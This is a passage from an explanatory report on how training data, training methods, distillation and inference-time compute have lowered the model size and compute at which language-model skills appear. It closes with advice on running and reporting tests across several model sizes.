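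Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can reduce its loss by storing biographies or by getting better at predicting web text, and training favours whichever reduces the loss more for the capacity it takes up. Storing facts has a constant value per unit of capacity, because all the biographies are equally common. Web text has diminishing returns, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. One can write a simple version of the condition for storing the facts as

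$$\frac{r}{1-r} > c\,M^{-(1+\alpha)},$$

where r is the share of biographies, M is the model's capacity, α is the exponent with which loss on web text falls, and c is a constant that depends on the two kinds of text. If α is 0.3 and a model needs a share of 30% to start storing biographies, a model with twice the capacity would need only about 15%.

This explains why more training text and more examples of a skill can have different effects. Extending the training with the same mixture leaves r unchanged, so a model below the threshold still gains more from learning the web text. It also means training on fewer facts can increase the number a model learns. When Gu and colleagues dropped some of the biographies at random and showed the rest more often, the models memorised significantly more of them. Adding shorter versions of the same facts also helped.

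Invented biographies are unusually uniform, and developers normally use much more than an 80% share of web text. However, Gu and colleagues found the same power law for facts from Wikipedia. They also saw thresholds in a task that needs calculation. They took a large collection of maths pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and mixed the result with web text. Accuracy again jumped at a certain model size and, for models of a fixed size, at a certain share of maths data in the mix.

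*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments on comparing entities, the composition of the training data determined which of three learning phases a model went through and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Examples that show the working

The format of the training examples can make the same sum easy or hard to learn. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a 10.6-million-parameter network from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits, using four formats.

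| Format | What the model writes for 128 + 367 | Examples needed for 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | Not reached: slightly over 85% with 10,000 |
| Reversed | 594 | More than 4,000 |
| Brief working | The digit and the carry at each step, then 495 | 2,000 |
| Detailed working | Every step in full, then 495 | 1,000 |

Reversing the answer helps because a model writes one token at a time. The sum 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1,000, so the first digit of an ordinary answer can depend on the last digits of both numbers. If the model starts from the right, each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry. With reversed answers, the network's addition went from very poor to almost perfect as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples.

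Accuracy also improved when Lee and colleagues made sure that the training set contained enough short sums and a balanced number of carries. If both numbers are random and below 1,000, only one sum in 10,000 has two single-digit numbers, and some patterns of carrying are rare.

A format that needs fewer examples can still need more text. Detailed working for this sum takes about 25 times as many characters as the plain version, so 1,000 detailed examples contain much more text than 4,000 reversed ones. The working doesn't have to be correct. When the researchers replaced the intermediate results with random ones, the network needed more examples but still reached full accuracy.

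The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, about 1,200 times the size of this network, got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right. The comparison is uneven because the small network learned only short sums and received each digit as a separate token. But it shows that three-digit addition does not in itself require billions of parameters.

It is less clear how far the small network learned addition in general. It still added correctly when the training set left out half of the numbers below 1,000. But when no training number ended in 5, its accuracy on sums with numbers ending in 5 fell to 66% in the reversed format. It also did badly on numbers longer than those it had trained on. According to *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), longer numbers remain an open challenge.

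The explanation of why reversing works may also be too simple. If the network learned the method taught in school, it should learn the last digit first and work leftwards. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tracked the errors on each digit while small networks learned to add four numbers, and the networks did not learn the digits in that order in either format.

### Test-like text and leaked questions

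The equal-practice experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests that a falling threshold on MMLU could reflect better preparation for the test instead of more knowledge. The scores of the small open models fit that explanation. Instruction tuning raised the MMLU scores of Llama 3.2, Gamayun and Gemma 3 by 14 to 17 points, but slightly lowered those of Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and OLMo 2, which had probably already learned to handle questions with lettered answers in pre-training.

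Gemma 3 would count as below the threshold before tuning and well above it afterwards. But format can't explain all the differences between models, because the tuned models still range from 39.8% to 59.7%.

Leaked test questions would be a more serious problem, because a model could memorise the answers without learning the subject. MMLU's questions have been public for years, and we can't tell from its scores alone whether a model had seen them. The addition experiment is much less exposed to this problem, because Lee and colleagues tested the network only on pairs of numbers that were not in its training set. The changes in format raised its accuracy on those pairs. So the general claim that data can lower a threshold doesn't depend on MMLU, but exactly how far the threshold fell on MMLU is uncertain.

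### What a small model gives up

If capacity is limited, teaching a small model one skill may leave less room for others. The MNN-Pocket developers write that subjects compete more strongly in small models, and Gu and colleagues attribute their thresholds to this competition. They also warn that a larger share of specialised text can harm what a model learns from the rest.

Factual knowledge seems to be the hardest thing to fit into a small model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) scores models from 0 to 1 on factual questions. Qwen2.5-0.5B gets 0.17, although it slightly outscored the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU. NVIDIA's Nemotron models get 0.34 with 9 billion parameters, 0.45 with 30 billion and 0.61 with 120 billion, and the largest gets 0.70. These models differ in more than size, but the trend is consistent with facts taking up parameters.

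Training on more text has not solved this so far. Qwen3-0.6B is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-0.5B, and its family's training data is twice as large (36 trillion tokens, against the 18 trillion listed for Qwen2.5), but it scores only 0.11 on the same factual questions. The newer training may have favoured reasoning over facts, so this doesn't prove that the smaller model had no room for more facts. Still, a claim that a half-billion-parameter model now matches an older one with 7 billion parameters should specify the test.

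## How do training methods let smaller models acquire a skill?

Developers can also lower the size at which a skill appears by changing how they train a model. Much smaller models have learned procedures this way, such as following instructions and working through a maths problem, but these methods have been less effective at giving them factual knowledge.

### Instruction following from 68 billion to 1.3 billion parameters

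A model that follows instructions can do a task from a description, without solved examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues describe three steps in which smaller models acquired this skill.

| Model | Parameters | What was new | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 68 billion | Fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions | Results on unseen tasks |
| T0 | 11 billion | The same idea in an encoder-decoder model | Results on unseen tasks |
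| InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | Fine-tuning plus rewards based on human feedback | Ratings by people |

Google's FLAN experiments fine-tuned LaMDA models on instructions. This made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks and helped only those with 68 billion or more. T0 later showed a similar benefit with 11 billion parameters. It has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt using context on both sides of each token, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Wei and colleagues note that such models usually do better after fine-tuning than models that only read left to right.

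OpenAI changed the training objective for InstructGPT by having people judge the model's replies, then using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the kinds of reply they liked more likely. Raters then preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to much larger models across a broad set of uses.

The total drop is about fiftyfold, but the last step changed both the training and the test, which went from answering correctly on unfamiliar benchmarks to writing replies that people like. The series therefore doesn't show that a 1.3-billion-parameter model could do everything FLAN did. The step from FLAN to T0 is better evidence against a 68-billion-parameter minimum, because both models were tested on unseen tasks.

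### A short extra stage of training

T0 differed from FLAN in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) came closer to a controlled comparison in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*. They took PaLM models, which Google had trained only to predict the next token, and trained them a little longer on the same mixture of text with a different objective.

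In half of this extra training, called UL2R, the model received the start of a passage and had to write the rest. In the other half, it had to restore stretches the researchers had cut out. Some averaged 3 tokens, and others averaged 32 tokens or made up as much as half of the passage. The model could also use context on both sides of each token in its input, much as Brown and colleagues had recommended after GPT-3 failed at Word in Context.

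For the 540-billion-parameter model, the extra stage used 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the original training. A version that received this stage partway through training matched the finished PaLM's average score on 26 standard tasks, although the finished PaLM had used 2.35 times as much compute. That ratio is approximate because the researchers tried only three checkpoints at this size.

They also tested 21 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM had either taken off only at 540 billion parameters or still did badly at that size. At 540 billion, UL2R improved 19 of the 21 and raised the average from 64.3 to 67.7. The smaller models gained more interesting things:

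- On counterfactual questions, checking claims against a passage, and spotting the odd metaphor, scores took off at 62 billion parameters instead of 540 billion.
- On detecting sarcasm and finding the moral of a fable, the 8-billion-parameter model with UL2R beat the original 62-billion-parameter one.
- On following directions and naming a shape from its drawing commands, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the original 540-billion-parameter one.

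That last result is less impressive than it sounds for the directions task, which asks whether a walker ends up back at the start, because the answer is yes or no and the original 540-billion-parameter model got 55.3%, barely better than guessing. The gains were also uneven. The 62-billion-parameter model's average on four common-sense tests rose only from 80.5% to 80.7%.

The training text was the same, so new information can't explain why some skills appeared in smaller models. Tay and colleagues credit the new training task and the two-sided context, but they changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

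### Writing out the working

The model size needed for mathematical reasoning has fallen further than for any of these tasks. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include the working, so the model writes out its own steps before answering. In 2022, this improved LaMDA's results on maths word problems over an ordinary prompt only in versions with at least 68 billion parameters and 1.3×10²³ FLOP. (Wei and colleagues round the parameter count to about 100 billion in their text.)

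That threshold applied to prompting. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write intermediate results, doing so began to help with eight-digit addition at just 40 million parameters. Addition is much more uniform than word problems, so the two figures are for different skills. Still, the result shows that small models could use written steps if they had been trained to write them.

It was hard to get enough training examples because writing out full reasoning is slow and somewhat expensive for people. Two methods have since reduced the need for human-written reasoning. One rewards a model for reaching right answers, whatever reasoning it uses, and the other trains it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

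### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described both methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the first, it needed only questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a single result or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each question 16 times. Training then compares the reward r of each attempt with those of the other attempts at the same question:

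$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and right answers earn 1 point and wrong ones 0, then A is 1.73 for the right attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. The model can learn this way without being shown how to reach the answer.

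If all 16 attempts are wrong, however, the model learns nothing about solving the problem, because the attempts don't differ in correctness. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will have at least one success in only 1.6% of groups of 16. The method therefore works best on skills that a model already has to some degree. DeepSeek's main model, with 671 billion parameters, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME competition.

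DeepSeek had earlier tried this on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their performance on AIME did not improve meaningfully. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. The company concluded that the method depends heavily on a model's capacity and advised researchers to use large models.

Results in its appendix complicate that advice. Reinforcement learning brought Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, to 22.3% on the same competition, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. On the 2025 competition, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So seven billion parameters can't have been too few in general. The earlier 7-billion-parameter model was more likely held back by what it had learned before reinforcement learning began, although DeepSeek did not test this.

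### Distillation from a larger reasoning model

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek used R1, its finished reasoning model, to collect about 800,000 samples, then fine-tuned openly available Qwen and Llama models on them. The students got no reinforcement learning of their own.

The table gives percentages of correct answers. The vote column uses the most common of 64 answers to each problem. MATH-500 is the same set as MATH500 earlier, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. GPT-4o is a general OpenAI model from 2024 without this kind of reasoning training.

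| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 (teacher), 671 billion | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
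| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student scores higher than GPT-4o on both maths tests but far below it on science and programming. DeepSeek writes that this student outperforms "the best closed-source models", which is true only excluding reasoning models, since OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024. Size still affects the students' scores, but much less on MATH-500 than on programming.

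The student's 1.5 billion parameters are a 45-fold reduction from the 2022 threshold for chain-of-thought prompting, but training it did not take less compute. Its developers started from an extensively trained model. Pre-training Qwen2.5 at that size took about 1.7×10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA had used. The student can solve far harder problems than LaMDA could with about the same compute.

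By 2026, developers had reduced both model size and training compute further. The 950-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1 scored 15.5 on AIME. Its pre-training took about 2.4×10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of what one would expect much easier problems to require based on the 2022 threshold.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's distilled models outperformed the small models it tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek applied both methods to Qwen2.5 at 32 billion parameters, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation. Distillation gives a model complete solutions to imitate, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning first has to find them by trial and error.

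But a distilled model depends on its teacher, and its compute figure normally leaves out the compute used for the teacher. The 1.5-billion-parameter result doesn't show that anyone could have reached it without first training a large model. DeepSeek expects further advances to need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Computation at the time of use

The table already contains two scores for each model on the same problems. The smallest student gets 28.9% with one answer and 52.7% with a vote of 64, nearly the 55.5% that the 7-billion-parameter student gets with one. Extra computation during use can therefore stand in for size, at a price. A common approximation for the cost of a problem is

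$$\text{FLOP per problem} \approx 2\,N\,T\,k,$$

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, T the number of tokens per answer and k the number of answers. If both students write answers of the same length, the small one needs about 14 times as much computation for its 64 answers as the larger one needs for a single answer. The small model still takes less memory, which may matter more on a phone.

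Voting only works if the right answer is the most common one. A model that gives the right answer 30% of the time and scatters its errors will almost always be right after voting, but if it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes will make it more likely to fail. Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by just 4 points. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed voting over several chains of thought as another technique that helped LaMDA only from 68 billion parameters, but it now adds 24 points to the score of a model with 1.5 billion.

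A model can also use the computation to write one long answer, checking its steps and going back if something fails. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Sixteen GPT-4o answers would contain more tokens than one R1 answer, but a vote among 16 barely raised GPT-4o's score. So the gain from longer reasoning depends on training the model to use it.

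Raising the limit on answer length can even make accuracy jump. Late in the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both rose sharply at that point, though the number of parameters stayed the same.

A claim that a model of a certain size can or can't solve AIME problems is incomplete without the number of attempts, how the tester chose among them and the length allowed. Most of the size thresholds from 2020 to 2022 are for one short answer. Comparing them with the scores of today's reasoning models therefore mixes the effects of newer training with the effects of different limits on attempts and length.

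### How fast does the required compute fall?

Several groups have tried to sum up all these improvements as a yearly rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which every parameter and every training token counts for more as the years pass:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}.$$

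Here t is the time in years, and g_N and g_D are the rates of improvement. The compute needed for a fixed loss halved about every 8 months, so it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of about 5 down to 1.8. The estimate covers only text prediction in pre-training, so it leaves out chain of thought, fine-tuning and everything DeepSeek did after pre-training.

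Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured skills instead. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number C for each model, and related it to training compute F by

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Within a family of models trained by one recipe, the slope k measures how much capability rises with compute. A better recipe raises the intercept b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k) that year. At the central values of Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, this factor is about 6.

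The result is very sensitive to k, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of four models each. The first two generations of LLaMA imply a rate of 5 and 4 times a year, respectively, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20. The full range is 1 to 50. The analysis also excludes distilled models, because their own training compute doesn't reflect what the teacher contributed. That is sensible for the purpose, but it leaves out one of the main ways small models have gained skills.

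MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. The post, from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how quickly later developers can match a capability level that others have already reached. For each level on a published index of model capability, the author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least training compute. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives a factor of 60. He forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

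Some of that fall probably isn't a real reduction in compute, because newer models are more likely to have trained on test-like material and reasoning models move some computation from training to use. The average also depends on which models are included. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 lowers it from 60 to 44, though the median stays at 16. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, accepts that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of catching up.

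Researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law", under which the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every three and a half months, or falls about elevenfold a year. Developers can achieve much of that reduction by training small models on far more text, so it is weak evidence about changes in compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates of the halving time: 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the 2024 estimate above, and the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the agreement isn't strong evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds rates of several-fold a year for pre-training but advises against trusting the exact numbers.

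Small differences in the rate quickly lead to large differences in the threshold. If a skill first appears at 3.1×10²³ FLOP, the training compute of the largest GPT-3 model, the estimates imply the following thresholds three years later.

| Fall per year | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time (no fall) | Lowest value in the Rosetta Stone range | 3.1×10²³ |
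| 3 times | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 1.1×10²² |
| 6 times | Central Rosetta Stone estimate | 1.4×10²¹ |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 7.6×10¹⁹ |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.4×10¹⁸ |

The budget in the bottom row would be enough to train a model of 10 million parameters on about 23 billion tokens. Such a model seems very unlikely to match GPT-3's score on MMLU, however good the training recipe.

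We can compare the table with an actual case. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU. About five years later, the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 42.6% with roughly a ninth of the compute, so the compute needed fell by only about 1.5 times a year. That is a lower bound on progress, because OLMo 2's developers trained a small model for much longer than is efficient, and someone trying to minimise training compute could surely have used less. Still, it is far below 6 times a year, let alone 60.

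### Why one skill may not follow the average

The Rosetta Stone paper assumes that one number describes everything a model can do, but some of its own results contradict this. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a software engineering test and worse on one that uses images. A new method can also help some skills much more than others. The UL2R stage improved 19 tasks but lowered PaLM's score on English proverbs from 91.2 to 87.5 and on putting events in order from 92.3 to 86.5.

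The rate may also depend on the starting amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. Most of the rest came from training smaller models on more text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Because these changes save more compute at large scale, the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP might be only 20-fold.

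For example, if a new design needs C^0.9 operations where the old one needed C, it saves a factor of 250 at C = 10²⁴ FLOP but only 40 at 10¹⁶. A rate of progress measured on the largest models would then be too high for small ones. MIT FutureTech's summary of the same work, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, adds that progress can look exponential against one older design and be zero against another.

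These measurements concern pre-training, so they don't rule out large gains from distillation or reinforcement learning at small scale. Those gains are unlikely to be steady, since a new architecture or a strong new teacher model can greatly lower the size needed for a skill in a few months, after years of little change.

A skill may also depend on something that better training can't compress much, and facts are the most likely example. Based on an average improvement of 6 times a year, Qwen3-0.6B should have recalled more facts than the older Qwen2.5-0.5B, but it recalled fewer.

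## How should a test across several model sizes be run?

An average rate of progress can't show at what size a particular skill appears in a particular family of models. To find that out, someone has to test the family, and the results are easiest to trust if the tester works in roughly this order:

1. Write down the skill and the result that will count as having it.
2. Choose a model ladder, or checkpoints from existing training runs.
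3. Fix the prompt, the number of attempts and the maximum answer length, and use them for every model.
4. Choose one continuous measure and one success measure, and work out what guessing would score on each.
5. Decide how many test items and training runs to use.
6. Fit a curve to the results of the smaller models.
7. Predict the largest model's result from that curve, then test the model.
8. Report the threshold with an interval, and state which sources of error the interval leaves out.

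The early steps are meant to stop the tester from choosing the prompt, measure or cutoff that gives the neatest curve. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added another safeguard in *From Copying to Composition*. After settling their analyses on one set of prompts, they generated 320 new ones and repeated the tests. All nine of their predictions about the direction of an effect held on the new prompts.

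Another of their checks failed for two models in 16-bit arithmetic but passed in 32-bit arithmetic. Continuous measures are sensitive to such details. In 16-bit arithmetic, the log-probability of the same answer could differ by up to 2.6, a factor of 13 in probability, depending on whether the software processed prompts one at a time or in batches. In 32-bit arithmetic, the difference was under 0.001.

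### How many attempts and how many runs?

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} \quad \text{(for small } p\text{)}.$$

The same formula works for training runs, with p as the share of runs that learn the skill.

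| Chance of success each time | Chance that three tries all fail | Tries needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 30% | 34% | 9 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 2,995 |

If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing even one success. After 300 attempts without a success, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

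Repeated attempts at the same item can reveal less than attempts at new items. Suppose a tester makes 30 attempts at each of 100 items. If the model has a 0.1% chance of solving any item on each attempt, this is as good as trying 3,000 different items once. But if the model always solves one item in 1,000 and never solves the rest, the test has less than a 10% chance of including an item it can solve. When new items are easy to generate, it is safer to use more items and fewer attempts at each.

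A single success means little if the model could have guessed the answer. Guessing on a four-option test gives an average score of 25%, so the tester needs to show that the model reliably scores higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 27%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs about 3,000 items, and many benchmarks have fewer.

The number of training runs constrains the test much more than the number of items. If 30% of runs learn a skill, three runs will all fail to learn it about a third of the time, and a developer needs nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Baherwani and colleagues had ten runs per size, which still gives only a rough estimate of that share. If three of ten succeed, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even if all ten succeed, as they did for string repetition at 160 and 410 million parameters, the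 true share could be as low as 74%.

Repeating runs is more practical with small models because each run takes less compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size. *Small-Scale Experiments* calculates that one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 at 34 million.

### Tuning the small models

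A run may also fail because of bad tuning rather than bad luck. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. They fitted a scaling law for loss to the models with up to 34 million parameters, made design decisions using the models with 67 and 134 million, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final check.

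With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 it was still unreliable, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Earlier researchers had concluded that models this small don't follow scaling laws, probably because nobody had tuned the models thoroughly enough.

Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations at each size therefore has a 28% chance of a near-best small model and a 73% chance of a near-best larger one. Too little tuning tends to make the small models look worse than they could, which exaggerates the benefit of size and could even produce an apparent jump.

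The number of settings that matter also falls as models grow. In theory, the gap between the best of M random runs and the true optimum shrinks as

$$\text{gap} \propto M^{-2/\gamma},$$

where γ is the effective number of settings, which is usually lower than the actual number because many hardly affect the result. If 100 runs are enough when γ is 2, about 14 are enough when it is 1, and a developer would need some 860 when it is 3. This calculation ignores luck between runs with the same settings.

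A developer may not need 256 runs per size. The random search covered a very wide range, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and people who start from settings known to work should find good ones sooner. The researchers used the same seeds throughout, so their results can't show how much luck adds to the problem. They also forecast loss rather than skills.

Even well-tuned small models support only a modest extrapolation. Independent fits, each using 128 runs at each of four sizes, agreed near the data but diverged further out. A calculation in the appendix shows which measurements matter most. Take four sizes spaced equally on a logarithmic scale and a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their losses, y₁ to y₄. The forecast for the next size up is

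$$\hat{y}_5 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,y_1 + 0\,y_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,y_3 + y_4.$$

An error at the largest fitted size carries over in full to the forecast, while an error at the second smallest has no effect on it. It therefore makes sense to run many small models, which take little compute, but to use most of the compute near the largest size. The researchers derive an optimal split of compute across sizes from this but have not yet tried it.

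### Public model families

Few people can train their own set of models at several sizes. Many of the experiments described so far used the Pythia models, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues designed for such comparisons (*Pythia*, 2023). They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text in the same order and has 154 public checkpoints. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the alternatives at the time were less suitable because the training data differed slightly between GPT-Neo models, some BLOOM models had only three partly trained checkpoints, and Cerebras-GPT had none.

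The Pythia models' names understate their range of sizes. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from the network's internal form, when comparing model sizes. Without them, the "70M" model has 19 million parameters and the largest has 11.3 billion, about 600 times as many, while the names imply a ratio of about 170. The researchers also put consistency ahead of performance, for instance by using the same batch size for every model. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't guarantee that all eight models are equally well tuned.

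*PolyPythias* (2025) helps test whether a result is due to luck by adding 45 training runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five small sizes. It found that overall, results are largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This need not conflict with the large differences Baherwani and colleagues found in the same models, since they looked at single narrow skills.

OLMo 2 is newer and much more capable than Pythia. It comes in versions with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists further versions of each from successive stages of tuning for chat, so a tester can also check whether a skill appears only after that tuning. The larger models did not all train on the same amount of text, but testers can compare checkpoints saved after the same amount, as Liu and colleagues did for the three smaller sizes over the first trillion tokens. They left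 out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because those models performed poorly, which was reasonable for studying the order in which models learn skills. A test for a threshold should include them, though, because their results help show the size at which performance starts to rise.

A tester can also vary the training text by using the public DataDecide models. Hu and colleagues took the runs for training NeuNeu from these models.

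It is best not to mix finished models and mid-run checkpoints on one curve. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle lacks that improvement. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, including this final phase reduced the squared error of the loss forecast by 98%.

Mixing model families is worse. Yang and colleagues gave 17 models a task with made-up word endings. A prompt might define "-or" as "big" and "-nak" as "many" and show other combinations. The model then has to identify the form of "wug" that means "big" and "many", which is "wug-or-nak". The table gives the share of prompts on which each model rated the correct form highest of four options.

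| Family | Results by number of parameters | First size above chance (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion: 1%; 1.5 billion: 17%; 3 billion: 83%; 7 billion: 95% | 3 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion: 11%; 7 billion: 69%; 13 billion: 79% | 7 billion |
| Pythia | 410 million: 3%; 1.4 billion: 5%; 2.8 billion: 12%; 6.9 billion: 3%; 12 billion: 7% | None |

Within Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, larger models do better. But someone who compared one model from each family, say Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (83%), OLMo 2 with 7 billion (69%) and Pythia with 12 billion (7%), would conclude that the skill declines with size. Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, which probably explains a large part of the difference, but the comparison can't prove it. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), which reanalyses four public models from three families, notes that the family, size, training text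 or recipe, data order, checkpoint spacing and chance all change together in such a comparison.

### Reporting a threshold as a crossing

Naming the smallest model that passed makes a threshold depend on which sizes someone happened to train. It is better to fit a curve through all the results and report where it crosses a level fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues did this for training checkpoints, using an S-shaped curve that one can write as

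$$s(x) = a + \frac{b-a}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}},$$

where x is the logarithm of the number of training tokens, a is the floor, b is the ceiling, and k and m set the steepness and position of the rise. The curve crosses the level c at

$$x_c = m - \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{b-c}{c-a}.$$

With the logarithm of model size as x, the same method gives a threshold in parameters.

To get an interval, they randomly drew a set of the same size from their original test items, with replacement, and fitted the curve again. They did this 300 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the crossings.

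| Model | Chooses the right form more often than chance | Writes the right form on 15% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 1.46 trillion tokens (1.27–1.68) | 3.59 trillion (3.29–4.02) |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 1.83 trillion (1.48–2.31) | 8.4 trillion (extrapolated) |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Not reached by 0.3 trillion | Not reached by 0.3 trillion |

The 7-billion-parameter model could choose the right form after about 1.5 trillion tokens but needed more than twice as many to write that form with any regularity. Reporting a single token count for "learning the skill" would hide that difference.

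These intervals account only for variation from the choice of test items. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on new prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model crossed chance at 1.79 trillion tokens, outside the first interval. If the second estimate is about as uncertain as the first, the two differ by a little over two standard errors, which is unusual but not extraordinary. The intervals also omit random variation between training runs, because each model was trained only once. The table therefore gives no good reason to think that the 13-billion-parameter model learned to choose the right form later than the smaller one.

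The estimate of 8.4 trillion tokens shows the danger of reporting a crossing beyond the data. It comes from extending a fitted curve past the end of a training run of about 5 trillion tokens. The finished model wrote the right form on 33% of prompts after far fewer than 8.4 trillion tokens, probably because its last stage of training used different text. A similar stage helped the 7-billion-parameter model. In 8% of the redrawn samples, the fitted curve never reached 15%. Yang and colleagues calculate their intervals from the remaining samples, but when more than 2.5% of samples never cross, a 95% interval has no upper end. A better entry would have been "not reached by 5 trillion tokens", like the entries for Pythia.

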